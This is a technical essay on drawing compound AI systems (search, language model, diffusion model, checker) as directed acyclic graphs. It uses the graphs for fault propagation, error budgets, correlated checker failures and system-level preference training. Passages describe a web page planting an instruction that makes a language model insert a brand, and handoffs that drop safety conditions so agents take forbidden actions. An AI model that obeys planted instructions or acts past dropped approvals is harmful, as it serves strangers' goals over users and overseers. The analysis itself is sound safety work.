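# Modelling compound AI systems as directed acyclic graphs, and what this gains for safety analysis

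## What a compound AI system is and how it is drawn as a graph

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts instead of a single model. The parts may be language models, image generators, search engines, ordinary programs, or checkers that approve or reject what the others produce. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes ChatGPT, for example, as a language model combined with the image generator DALL-E, a web browser plugin and other components. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is one way to draw such a system. It consists of nodes joined by one-way arrows, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting node.

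The term "compound AI system" dates from 2024, when Zaharia and colleagues used it in a post for the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the post's theme as the growing tendency for better AI performance to come from compound systems rather than from language models working alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the post's definition as systems that "tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components". This includes what other authors call multi-agent systems, language model pipelines or language model programs. Chen and colleagues require a large language model, at least one external component, and a design that coordinates them. A speech recogniser feeding a spam filter would therefore meet only the first definition. A graph can represent systems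 of either kind, so the wider definition works here.

Developers combine a language model with other components to work around the model's limits. Chen and colleagues list three: it can produce fluent falsehoods, it has no access to anything that happened after its training, and it can work with only a finite amount of text at once. Better models ease the first and third limits. The second follows from how models work, so another component has to fetch newer information. A model that only outputs text also needs another program to send an email or run a calculation.

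### An illustrated answer

For example, a compound AI system might answer a request with three captioned pictures. It would have three kinds of component that need explaining, and a checker at the end.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, so the same prompt can give different text on different runs. Language models make a compound system flexible because they can turn almost any request and any source material into a caption, a plan or a search query.

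A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps, guided by a caption. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same caption.

A tool call is a request to a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a mail server. It brings in information the model lacks or acts on the world. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, gives emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction as examples. Even a tool that follows fixed rules can return different results, as a search can when the web changes.

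The randomness is hard to remove. In *QUIVER*, a framework for measuring how changes spread through compound systems, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) ran a company's production chat pipeline three times on each of 500 requests. They set the sampling temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable, but at least one component's output still differed in 92.4% of their comparisons.

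In the illustrated-answer system, a user sends a request x, for instance "show me in three pictures how a volcano forms". A search tool takes x and returns a web page w. The language model takes x and w and writes three captions, y1, y2 and y3, each in a separate call. The diffusion model makes image z1 from caption y1, z2 from y2 and z3 from y3. A checker takes x and the three images and returns a verdict v, either to publish the images or to block them. The middle of this system, where captions go to an image generator, is one of the two test cases in Wang and colleagues. The search tool and the checker make it more like a real product.

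| Node | What it holds | What produces it | Nodes that feed it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | the request | the user | none |
| w | a web page | the search tool | x |
| y1, y2, y3 | the captions | the language model | x and w, for each caption |
| z1, z2, z3 | the images | the diffusion model | the caption with the same number |
| v | publish or block | the checker | x, z1, z2, z3 |

That makes nine nodes and fourteen arrows, which graph theorists call edges. The nodes that feed a node directly are its parents, which are listed in the last column of the table. A node's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on back, so the ancestors of z1 are y1, w and x. Its descendants are all the nodes it feeds, directly or through others. The web page w has seven descendants, which is every node except x and w itself. Caption y2 has only two, z2 and v. A node is not its own ancestor in the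 usage here, although *Chapter 5 Graphical Models*, from University of Oxford course notes, counts it as one.

The graph is acyclic because nothing flows backwards. Suppose the checker sent its complaints to the language model for another try. The path from y1 to z1 to v would then return to y1, and the drawing would contain a cycle. (Loops of this kind are common in practice and need separate treatment.)

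Every acyclic graph has a topological order, a list of the nodes in which all arrows point forward, so that each component runs only after those that feed it. Finding one is mechanical. Write down any node that has no incoming arrows, erase the arrows that leave it, and repeat. If the procedure stalls while arrows remain, the graph has a cycle. For the illustrated answer it can give

x, w, y1, y2, y3, z1, z2, z3, v

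but the system could equally well finish z1 before it starts on y2. With x and w at the front and v at the end, the six nodes in between can come in any order that puts each caption before its own image, which allows 90 valid orders. In all 90 the web page precedes every caption. Nodes z1 and y2 can come either way round, because neither feeds the other.

The arrow from w to y1 means that the page may influence the caption, although the language model might ignore the page on a given run. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means that nothing passes directly between two nodes. There is no arrow from w to v, so the checker gives its verdict without seeing the page. There are also no arrows among the captions, which is correct only because the language model writes each one in a separate call without seeing the others.

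It is easy to leave dependencies out of the graph. In the version that Wang and colleagues implement, the language model writes all the captions as one text, which the system then splits, so later captions can depend on earlier ones. An accurate graph needs either a single node for all the captions or extra arrows from y1 to y2 and y3 and from y2 to y3. Their diagram shows three unconnected captions, though the formula in their description of the experiment treats the text as one piece.

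### Three different things called "the graph"

The table above treats each piece of data as a node, as Wang and colleagues do. Their nodes are the input, the intermediate outputs and the final outputs, and a single model generates each node except the input from that node's parents. The word "graph" has at least two other uses in this literature, and they give different pictures of the same system.

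Nilayam and Nayak use the components themselves as nodes. Their "typed pipeline graph" consists of the nodes, the arrows between them, an output type for each node and a function for each node. The type might be a category, a ranked list, a structured record or free text. The function takes the parents' outputs and gives a probability distribution over the node's possible outputs, which is how the formalism represents randomness. Anything from outside the system, such as the user's request, enters as a node without parents.

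The worked example has five components: a query rewriter, a signal analyser, a retrieval step, a planner and a composer that writes the reply. Six arrows connect them. The arrows are written out, so a reader can check them. The planner has three parents in the list but four in the sentence next to it.

The word's other use is for an execution trace, the record of a single run. In OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a trace is a directed acyclic graph of "spans". Each span represents one operation and has a name, start and finish times, other attributes, and the identifier of its parent span.

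"Parent" has a different meaning in a trace, and the difference matters for safety analysis. An operation's parent is typically the operation that started it, whether or not the parent supplied any data. In the illustrated-answer system, a controlling program might well start all eight operations: one search, three captions, three images and one check. The trace would then have one root with eight children, and no parent-child edge would join the search to the captions it influenced. An analyst would have to recover that connection from logged inputs and outputs, or from "links", a second kind of connection in the standard. OpenTelemetry recommends links for an operation that gathers the results of several others, as the checker does with the images.

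The diffusion model, which runs three times per request, shows how far apart the three pictures are:

- With components as nodes, it is one node, with one arrow arriving from the language model and one leaving for the checker. The number three appears nowhere in the drawing. Nilayam and Nayak count how often each node runs separately, from the record of each run.
- With data as nodes, it appears as three nodes, z1, z2 and z3, and one has to remember that the same model stands behind all of them.
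- In a trace it is three spans, each with its own start and finish time, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a call to a generative model. If the second call timed out and the system retried it, there would be four spans, and the other two drawings would stay the same.

Which graph to use depends on the fault. If someone has tampered with the diffusion model, the component graph locates the problem at a single node. In the data graph, the same problem appears as three faulty images, which an analyst could mistake for unrelated accidents if they forgot that the images share a model. If only caption y2 is bad, the data graph shows that the damage can reach only z2 and v. The component graph has a single arrow from the language model to the diffusion model, so one bad caption looks the same as three.

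In practice, the choice is less strict than this suggests. For a public question-answering pipeline that searches twice, Nilayam and Nayak draw two query-writing nodes and two retrieval nodes, although both rounds do the same kind of work. Lee and colleagues note that each node in an acyclic graph runs at most once per pass through the system. A single diffusion node fits that rule only if its three calls count as one batch. Some tools keep two graphs. AgentSeer, as described in *ExecWeave* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, builds one graph of actions over time and another of components.

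*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the reusable template, the "realized graph" that a particular run uses, and the trace of what happened during that run. In the illustrated answer, the template and the realized graph are the same because every request goes through the same steps. They differ in systems that choose or build their steps while running.

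Not everyone who studies these systems uses an acyclic graph. Lee and colleagues catalogue 26 methods for improving compound systems. Nineteen of them represent the system as a graph, and eleven of those nineteen allow no cycles. The remaining seven of the 26 represent it as Python code or as a program in ordinary language, both of which allow loops. The acyclic graph is therefore a common simplification, and many working systems do not fit it without modification.

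### Where a fault enters and what it can reach

In safety analysis, the purpose of the graph is to show where an error, or a goal the user does not share, can enter the system and what it can reach.

In the illustrated answer, problems can enter at every stage. The web page comes from a stranger and may be wrong, or it may contain an instruction to the language model, such as to mention a certain brand in every caption. If the model complies, the page's author has inserted their own goal into the user's answer. The language model can also misread a good page. The diffusion model can add something to a picture that isn't in any caption, and the checker can approve content it should have blocked.

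The reach of each of these is the set of its descendants. By that measure, the web page is the worst place for a fault to start, since its descendants include all three captions, all three images and the verdict. The checker's verdict has no descendants, but it determines whether the images reach the public, and no later step can catch a mistake in it.

The checker's parents also affect which mistakes it can catch. It receives the request and the images, but not the page. If the page gives a false account of how volcanoes form and the system illustrates that account faithfully, the checker could catch the mistake only if it had already learned how volcanoes form.

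*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by a different group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), points out that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or where in the run something went wrong. The survey also separates influence from support: a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Arrows in a DAG show only influence, so an arrow from the web page to a caption does not mean that the page supports the caption.

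A node's descendants set an upper limit on how far its faults can spread, but only if the graph is complete. If the diffusion model kept a cache of earlier pictures and the graph omitted that cache, a fault in z1 could appear in z3 with no arrow between them.

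## How an acyclic graph splits a system's behaviour into one factor per component

A compound system that samples its text and images has a probability distribution over all the pages, captions, images and verdicts it could produce for a request. The graph splits this distribution into one factor per node, and each factor involves only one component and the data it receives directly.

The derivation starts from the chain rule of probability, which says that the joint probability of any quantities, taken in any order, is the product of the probability of each one given all those before it. If the nodes of the illustrated answer are ordered x, w, y1, y2, y3, z1, z2, z3, v, the second image contributes the term p(z2 | x, w, y1, y2, y3, z1), where the bar means "given". This term is unwieldy because it depends on six earlier nodes.

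The graph removes most of them. The diffusion model makes z2 from caption y2 and fresh random noise, and from nothing else. For a given y2, the request, the web page, the other captions and the first image make no difference to z2, so the term shrinks to p(z2 | y2). The same reasoning at every node gives the general factorisation, on which Wang and colleagues build their training method:

p(all outputs | x) = the product, over every node except x, of p(node | its parents)

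For the illustrated answer this becomes

p(w, y1, y2, y3, z1, z2, z3, v | x) = p(w | x) × p(y1 | x, w) × p(y2 | x, w) × p(y3 | x, w) × p(z1 | y1) × p(z2 | y2) × p(z3 | y3) × p(v | x, z1, z2, z3)

There are eight factors but only four components, because the language model and the diffusion model each supply three. If a developer replaces the search tool, only p(w | x) changes, even if the new tool returns very different pages. For the same reason, an analyst can redraw one intermediate output and rerun only what comes after it.

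The product above assumes that each image uses fresh random noise. If the system instead picks one random seed per request and uses it for all three images, z1 carries information about z2 even when both captions are known, and the product is wrong. Adding the seed to the graph as a node with arrows to all three images fixes this.

In principle, an analyst can also use the factorisation to calculate the probability of any final outcome, such as publishing a harmful picture, by summing the product of the factors over every combination of page, captions and images that leads to it. Wang and colleagues note that this sum is generally intractable because it runs over all possible sentences. The analyst can instead estimate the probability by running the system many times and counting how often the outcome occurs, or find an upper limit on it.

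### What a missing arrow claims

Every factor in the product is short because the graph has no arrow from some earlier node. If the real system does have such a connection, the formula is false. For example, Wang and colleagues' diagram, with its three unconnected captions, gives

p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x) × p(y3 | x) × p(z1 | y1) × p(z2 | y2) × p(z3 | y3)

Their language model writes the captions together, so the formula for their experiment has one joint factor, p(y1, y2, y3 | x), in place of the first three.

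The two formulas can give very different probabilities. The paper shows two runs of a request for three images of a cat growing angrier. In one, the cat was calm, then slightly irritated, then very angry. In the other, it was slightly annoyed, then angry, then furious. Suppose the model wrote only these two sequences, each half the time. The joint factor gives each sequence a probability of one half. The diagram's formula treats the three captions as independent, so it gives each of the eight possible combinations a probability of one eighth. Three quarters of the probability then falls on mixtures the model never writes, such as slightly annoyed, then slightly irritated, then very angry.

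The same mistake would distort a safety estimate. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to mention a brand, and the language model follows it in all three captions on 10% of runs and in none on the rest. An analyst who used a separate factor for each caption would calculate that 27.1% of answers contain at least one caption that mentions the brand and 0.1% contain three, but the true figure is 10% for both.

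Extra arrows are much less dangerous than missing ones. The chain rule allows any earlier node as a parent, so an unnecessary arrow makes a factor more complicated but not wrong. When a developer is unsure whether two nodes are connected, drawing the arrow is safer. The developer can also test for a connection directly by holding the request and the web page constant, running the language model many times, and checking whether the first caption helps to predict the second.

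### What the caption leaves out

The factor p(z1 | y1) contains neither the request nor the web page, so the image is conditionally independent of both given its caption. Suppose a teacher asks for the volcano pictures and adds that they are for six-year-olds and must show nobody hurt. If the language model writes "Pompeii during the eruption of AD 79" and leaves out the condition, the diffusion model receives the same input as if a historian had asked. It might still produce a gentle picture, by luck or because its training steers it away from gore, but not because of what the teacher asked. Only the checker can still apply the condition, because it receives the request directly, through its own arrow in the graph.

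Information theory has a general version of this, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount, in bits, by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, and it is zero when the two are independent. If X influences Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The information Y and Z together contain about X equals both I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) and I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The graph makes I(X; Z | Y) zero, and I(X; Y | Z) can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y). An image therefore can't contain more information about the request than its caption does.

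*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of loss in a two-stage system. A small language model (the compressor) summarises a long document to help answer a question, and a larger one (the predictor) answers it from the summary alone. On LongHealth, a set of questions about synthetic patient records, a compressor with 7 billion parameters led to 1.6 times the accuracy of one with 1.5 billion. Enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12%. The inequality would lead one to expect this, because even a larger predictor cannot read what the summary omits.

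He and colleagues also sorted the compressors' errors. The summary contained no answer in 33.3% of them, lacked necessary details in 30.4%, and contained a wrong answer in the remaining 36.3%. A wrong answer is arguably worse, since the predictor had no document to check it against.

Summaries sometimes improved accuracy, though. With compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on LongHealth was 4 percentage points higher than when GPT-4o worked from the full records. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits only the information available to a component, because GPT-4o was evidently not using the records fully.

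The team's direct estimate of mutual information compares how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is, on average, across all N documents in the sample. On web pages, summaries with higher estimates let a model predict text better (the correlation with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was −0.84). But the estimate can never exceed log N, which is about 4.3 bits for the 20 LongHealth documents, and the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors reached that limit. A summary gets the maximum score once it fits its own document far better than the other nineteen. A patient's name might be enough for that, so a summary with a perfect score could still omit the patient's allergy.

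Nilayam and Nayak cite this work as showing that information lost between stages is unrecoverable. That is true of a pure chain, but a designer can add an arrow that carries the information directly to a later stage. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tested the effect of such arrows on 21 language models that solved maths problems in several stages. In one version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, every stage also received the original problem, which amounts to adding arrows from x to all the later nodes. The largest difference came from gemma-3-12B, which solved 15.0% of one set of problems without the extra arrows and 55.5% with them. Replacing the original problem with filler text, in which its words were blanked out, recovered none of the lost accuracy on the benchmark where they tried it.

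The position of the new arrow also mattered. In a pipeline with one lossy handoff, supplying the problem again just after the handoff worked better than supplying it before, on all seven models tested. This makes sense because anything supplied earlier still has to pass through the same poor summary. Telling the summarising stage to keep the relationships between the quantities, as well as the quantities themselves, also reduced gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

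In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs between model calls that should have carried a safety condition, such as a ban on sending a document outside the company until a security review approves it. One call reviewed the full record and correctly identified what was blocking the action. A second wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without access to the full record. When the handoff stated the condition outright, the third call never chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the condition as binding, and the system chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In a separate test on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, restoring the full condition cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

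With the same damaged handoffs, a prompt to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. Many of the handoffs still mentioned the missing approval, but described it as a formality. The data-processing inequality covers conditions that a handoff drops entirely, but a system can also fail when a handoff mentions a condition without presenting it as a requirement. The rates under the experiment's baseline rules may be higher than in ordinary use, because those rules let the last model proceed despite mere caveats.

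### An error budget

The factorisation can also give an upper bound on how much imperfect components together increase the chance of harm. Suppose each component has an ideal counterpart that behaves as the developers intend. The real system can cause harm more often than the ideal one only if some component behaves differently from its counterpart, and the size of those differences limits the increase.

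The right measure of difference is the total variation distance, which *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes as the maximum gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to a single event. If two distributions are 0.02 apart, no event, including a harmful one, is more than two percentage points more likely under one than under the other. A component's deviation on a given input is the distance between the output distributions of the real and ideal components for that input.

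Now start with a system made entirely of ideal components and replace them with real ones, one at a time, in topological order. When the turn of the diffusion model comes, the search tool and the language model are already real, so the diffusion model receives just the captions it would receive in the real system. The checker after it is still ideal, and it is the same checker before and after the swap. It can't widen a difference between the two versions of its input. The swap therefore changes the probability of harm by at most the diffusion model's average deviation on those captions. Adding up the four swaps gives

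P(harm, real system) ≤ P(harm, ideal system) + the sum of the components' average deviations

With deviations of 0.005, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the calculation runs as follows.

| Component swapped in | Inputs on which to measure it | Average deviation | Largest possible rise in harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| search tool | users' requests | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| language model | requests, with the pages the real search tool returns | 0.02 | 0.025 |
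| diffusion model | captions the real language model writes | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| checker | requests, with the images the real diffusion model makes | 0.01 | 0.045 |

If the ideal system never caused harm, the real one would cause harm on at most 4.5% of requests. However, the ideal system may also cause harm, because components that each behave as intended can still cause harm in combination.

The deviations for the language model and the diffusion model are each totals over that model's three calls. If 0.02 and 0.01 were per-call figures, each would count three times and the limit would rise to 0.105.

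The budget holds whether or not the components' errors are independent. It also doesn't require knowing how errors grow or shrink along the arrows, because it treats every deviation as one that could end in harm.

A component's measured deviation depends heavily on the inputs used to test it. Nilayam and Nayak warn that tests of single components often use curated inputs, which may not resemble what the component receives from upstream. They call a test "distribution-faithful" if its inputs and the upstream inputs have similar distributions, within a threshold the tester chooses. For example, a language model that deviates by 0.02 on encyclopedia articles may do much worse on the pages a real search returns.

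Even a faithful average offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the inputs. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) proves a stricter version of the budget for two steps that covers this case. The total distance is at most the distance at the first step plus the largest distance at the second step over all possible inputs. This largest distance is the relevant one for web pages that strangers can edit, though it is much harder to measure than the average.

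The budget also assigns each fault to the component where it began. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "primary" from "propagated" errors in the vision systems of self-driving cars. A detector that misses a car in a clear picture makes a primary error. If it misses the car because the camera supplied a very noisy picture, the error is propagated. A deviation compares the real and the ideal component on the same input, so it leaves out errors that even an ideal detector would make with that picture. Pan and colleagues point out that logs from a running system don't label errors as primary or propagated. Adding up raw error counts from each stage would therefore count some faults twice. A related bound in *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) also counts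 upstream differences repeatedly, because for each node it adds two differences between the systems, one measured on the node and its parents together and one on the parents alone.

Total variation distance counts even a harmless rewording of text as a difference, so two equally good language models could be almost as far apart as possible. One solution is to define the ideal language model as the real one, except that it resamples any unacceptable caption until it gets an acceptable one. The deviation on a given input then equals the probability that the real model produces an unacceptable caption, which human graders can estimate from a sample.

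### Why error rates do not simply multiply

The budget ignores the faults the checker catches, so it can greatly overestimate the risk. A natural refinement is to multiply the failure rates. If the diffusion model produces an unacceptable image 1% of the time and the checker misses 10% of those, unacceptable images get through 0.1% of the time.

This works only if 10% is the miss rate on this diffusion model's own bad images. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability of a false acceptance as the probability that an output is wrong times the probability that the checker accepts it given that it is wrong. The paper recommends measuring the second probability directly, because it can be high even when overall accuracy is high. If 99% of the images are fine, a checker that approves everything is 99% accurate but misses every bad image.

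Multiplication is even riskier with a second checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad images. If their misses were independent, 1% of bad images would get past both. But suppose all the misses fall in the hardest fifth of bad images, where each checker independently misses half. Each checker still misses 10% overall, but 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of bad images now get past both, five times the rate if the misses were independent across all bad images.

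This is consistent with the graph. For any particular image, the two verdicts are independent, so their joint probability factorises. Across images they are correlated, because the same images are hard for both checkers. In general, the rate at which both miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their per-image miss rates, which here is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same quantity in terms of the correlation ρ between two models' errors. With miss rates p1 and p2,

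P(both miss) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

The example with the hard fifth corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, which is at the high end of what researchers find between real language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether fixed claims were true. The average correlation between the errors in their written verdicts was 0.25, and a pair of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time.

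Choosing a checker from another company is a common precaution that seems to help less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues also used two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the joint rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The joint rate depends on each model's own error rate as well as the correlation, so a more accurate second checker can be a better choice than a less closely related one.

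Larger panels show the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven families. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation was 0.391, and a standard formula for correlated votes then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

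independent votes' worth of information. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, since "wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 human annotators on questions that often divide people. But Kohli found about two effective votes on a different task as well, choosing the better of two responses.

With three or more models, even the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three checkers each miss half of all bad images, and every pair is independent, all three might miss the same image a quarter of the time or never. The pairwise figures would be identical in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. Out of 330 competition maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, whereas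 a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems the figure is imprecise, but no scheme that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on this sample. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for checkers in series. In that paper's model, extra checkers stop helping once the only remaining faults are in a blind spot that all the checkers share.

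What the components do with their answers also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure, in which both models are wrong, from error agreement, in which they give the same wrong answer. A checker that can only publish or block an image can miss a bad one only by publishing it, so joint failure is the relevant measure. When components vote among several possible answers, error agreement matters too, because differing wrong answers can't easily form a majority.

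In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The data covered 71 models, and more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

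Redundancy still has some value when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. They ran 48 programs written to the same specification on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

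Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Across 224 programming problems, voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that a designer who assumed independent failures would have expected, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three programs.

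## Training all the components together on judgements of the final output

Most of the feedback developers can collect on a compound system consists of system-level preferences, which are judgements that one final output is better than another. These preferences do not identify which component deserves the credit. For example, someone who receives three pictures of a volcano can judge whether they are better than another three, but not whether the captions used to generate them were better, because the system does not show the captions.

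The standard way of training a neural network doesn't extend across components either. It uses a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each of the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve the result. Software calculates the gradient backwards through a network, from output to input. The calculation can't continue through a caption passed between components, because text is made of whole words, which can't change by tiny amounts.

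A system's success rate alone is not enough to determine which component deserves credit for its results. Suppose a search tool finds the right page half the time and a language model writes well half the time. A system whose answer is good exactly when the page is right will succeed half the time, and so will one whose answer is good exactly when the writing is good. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that this ambiguity can arise in any system with at least two agents. Records that pair each result with the components' outputs can resolve it.

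### Preference training for a single model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train one language model on preferences without a separate model of what people like. Their method, DPO, starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output z has a hidden reward r(x, z) for the request x. The probability that a judge prefers z to another output z′ is then

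P(z preferred to z′ | x) = exp(r(x, z)) / (exp(r(x, z)) + exp(r(x, z′)))

How often each output wins a comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is 0, each output wins half the comparisons, and if it is 1, the output with the higher reward wins 73% of them.

The older approach fits a reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting point. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. The best model under this trade-off has an exact formula:

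p(z | x) = p_ref(z | x) × exp(r(x, z)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives

r(x, z) = β log[p(z | x) / p_ref(z | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible outputs. But it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels. With z_w for the winning output, z_l for the losing one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the quantity to minimise for each pair is

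loss = −log σ( β log[p(z_w | x) / p_ref(z_w | x)] − β log[p(z_l | x) / p_ref(z_l | x)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the winning output relative to the losing one, and adjusts the model most on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order.

### Extending the loss to a graph

Wang and colleagues extend DPO to compound systems under the name SysDPO. Their Direct variant applies the loss to everything the system produced in a run, intermediate outputs included. Because the graph splits a run's probability into one factor per node, the logarithm of that probability is a sum. Write D for the log ratio log(p/p_ref) of one node given its parents. For a system in which a language model writes the captions y together and a diffusion model draws three images, the loss for a winning and a losing run is

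loss = −log σ( β[D(y) + D(z1) + D(z2) + D(z3)] in the winning run − β[the same sum] in the losing run )

Each D involves one component. The recorded captions enter the image terms as fixed data, so no gradient has to pass through text, and ordinary software can train both models at once. However, the developer has to record the captions as well as the images and build a new dataset for each system design.

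The Direct variant assigns credit correctly only on average. It trains every component towards its output in the winning run and away from its output in the losing one. If the losing run had the better captions but its picture came out badly by chance, the language model still learns to avoid those captions. These errors should even out over many pairs, because runs with good captions win more often than they lose.

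Ben-Gal and Tong analyse the same trade-off in reinforcement learning. Giving every agent the system's reward produces a gradient that is correct on average but noisy, because each agent's update also depends on how well the others happened to do. They found that a system of nine agents learned faster from a signal that isolates each agent's contribution than from the shared reward, but they found no difference with three agents. Their agents competed to have their answer chosen, so a chain of components may behave differently.

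Some developers avoid the problem. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model that can create and direct sub-agents, its developers froze the sub-agents and trained only the orchestrator. They say they did this because it is unclear which agent deserves credit for a result, and because training them together is unstable.

### When nobody recorded the intermediate outputs

Most existing preference datasets contain only requests and final outputs. Wang and colleagues offer a Sampling variant for these datasets. It needs the probability of the final output alone, which is a sum over every text that the earlier components could have written. This sum is impossible to compute, so the method sums over a few candidates that are both probable and different from each other. It finds them with diverse beam search, which builds several texts in parallel and penalises those that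 resemble the ones already chosen. It generates new candidates after every update.

The gradient of this loss assigns credit more finely than the Direct variant does. It makes a draft more likely if that draft accounts for a larger share of the winning answer's probability than of the losing answer's. Suppose one model drafts an answer and another refines it, and the method samples two drafts, A and B. If 80% of the winning answer's probability comes through draft A, but only 30% of the losing answer's does, training makes A more likely and B less likely, in proportion to the gap of 50 percentage points.

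The drafts have to differ because if A and B are identical, each accounts for half of both answers in the same calculation, so the gaps are zero and the drafting model learns nothing from the pair. Ordinary random sampling often produces identical drafts. For a question about the plot of a *Hunger Games* film, it produced "Haymitch Abernathy" twice, while diverse beam search produced one draft with that name and one stating that the plot summary did not contain the answer.

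### A substitute for the diffusion model's probabilities

Both variants need the probability of a component's output given its input. Language models supply this directly, but diffusion models do not, because the denoising could have reached a finished image by countless paths. Wang and colleagues adapt a solution that other researchers developed for training diffusion models on their own:

1. Treat the whole path from noise to image as the output. Its probability is a product of simple factors, one for each of the T denoising steps.
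2. Reconstruct part of a plausible path by adding noise to the finished image, and use one randomly chosen step, multiplied by T, in place of all T steps.
3. Move the averaging over steps and noise outside the function −log σ. The function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this can only raise the loss, and the result is an upper bound.
4. Replace each log ratio with a difference in squared errors, by comparing how well the current model and the reference model predict the noise added to the image, given its caption.

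The bound falls when the diffusion model improves on the reference model's noise predictions more for winning images than for losing ones. A low bound guarantees a low loss, but the settings that minimise the bound may not minimise the loss. The Sampling variant can't use this substitute because it sums actual probabilities over several candidate captions.

### Captions and images

Wang and colleagues tested the Direct variant on requests for three images in which some attribute, such as brightness or coldness, steadily increases. GPT-4 wrote the requests, the language model Llama-3-8B wrote the captions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew four sequences for each request. A regressor, which is a model that outputs a number, scored each image for the attribute from 0 to 1. With scores a1, a2 and a3, the sequence as a whole received

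q = a3 − a1 − |a2 − (a1 + a3)/2|

Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the maximum q of 1, while 0, 1 and 0.9 give 0.35. The sequence with the higher q in each pair counted as preferred. Each request has four sequences, which make six pairs, so 250 requests for each of 40 attributes would make 60,000 pairs. The paper reports 6,000, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

| System | Average q | Images in the correct order |
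|---|---|---|
| before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| only the diffusion model trained | −0.03 | 38% |
| only the language model trained | 0.23 | 65% |
| no training, best of four sequences | 0.16 | 67% |
| both trained together | 0.25 | 73% |

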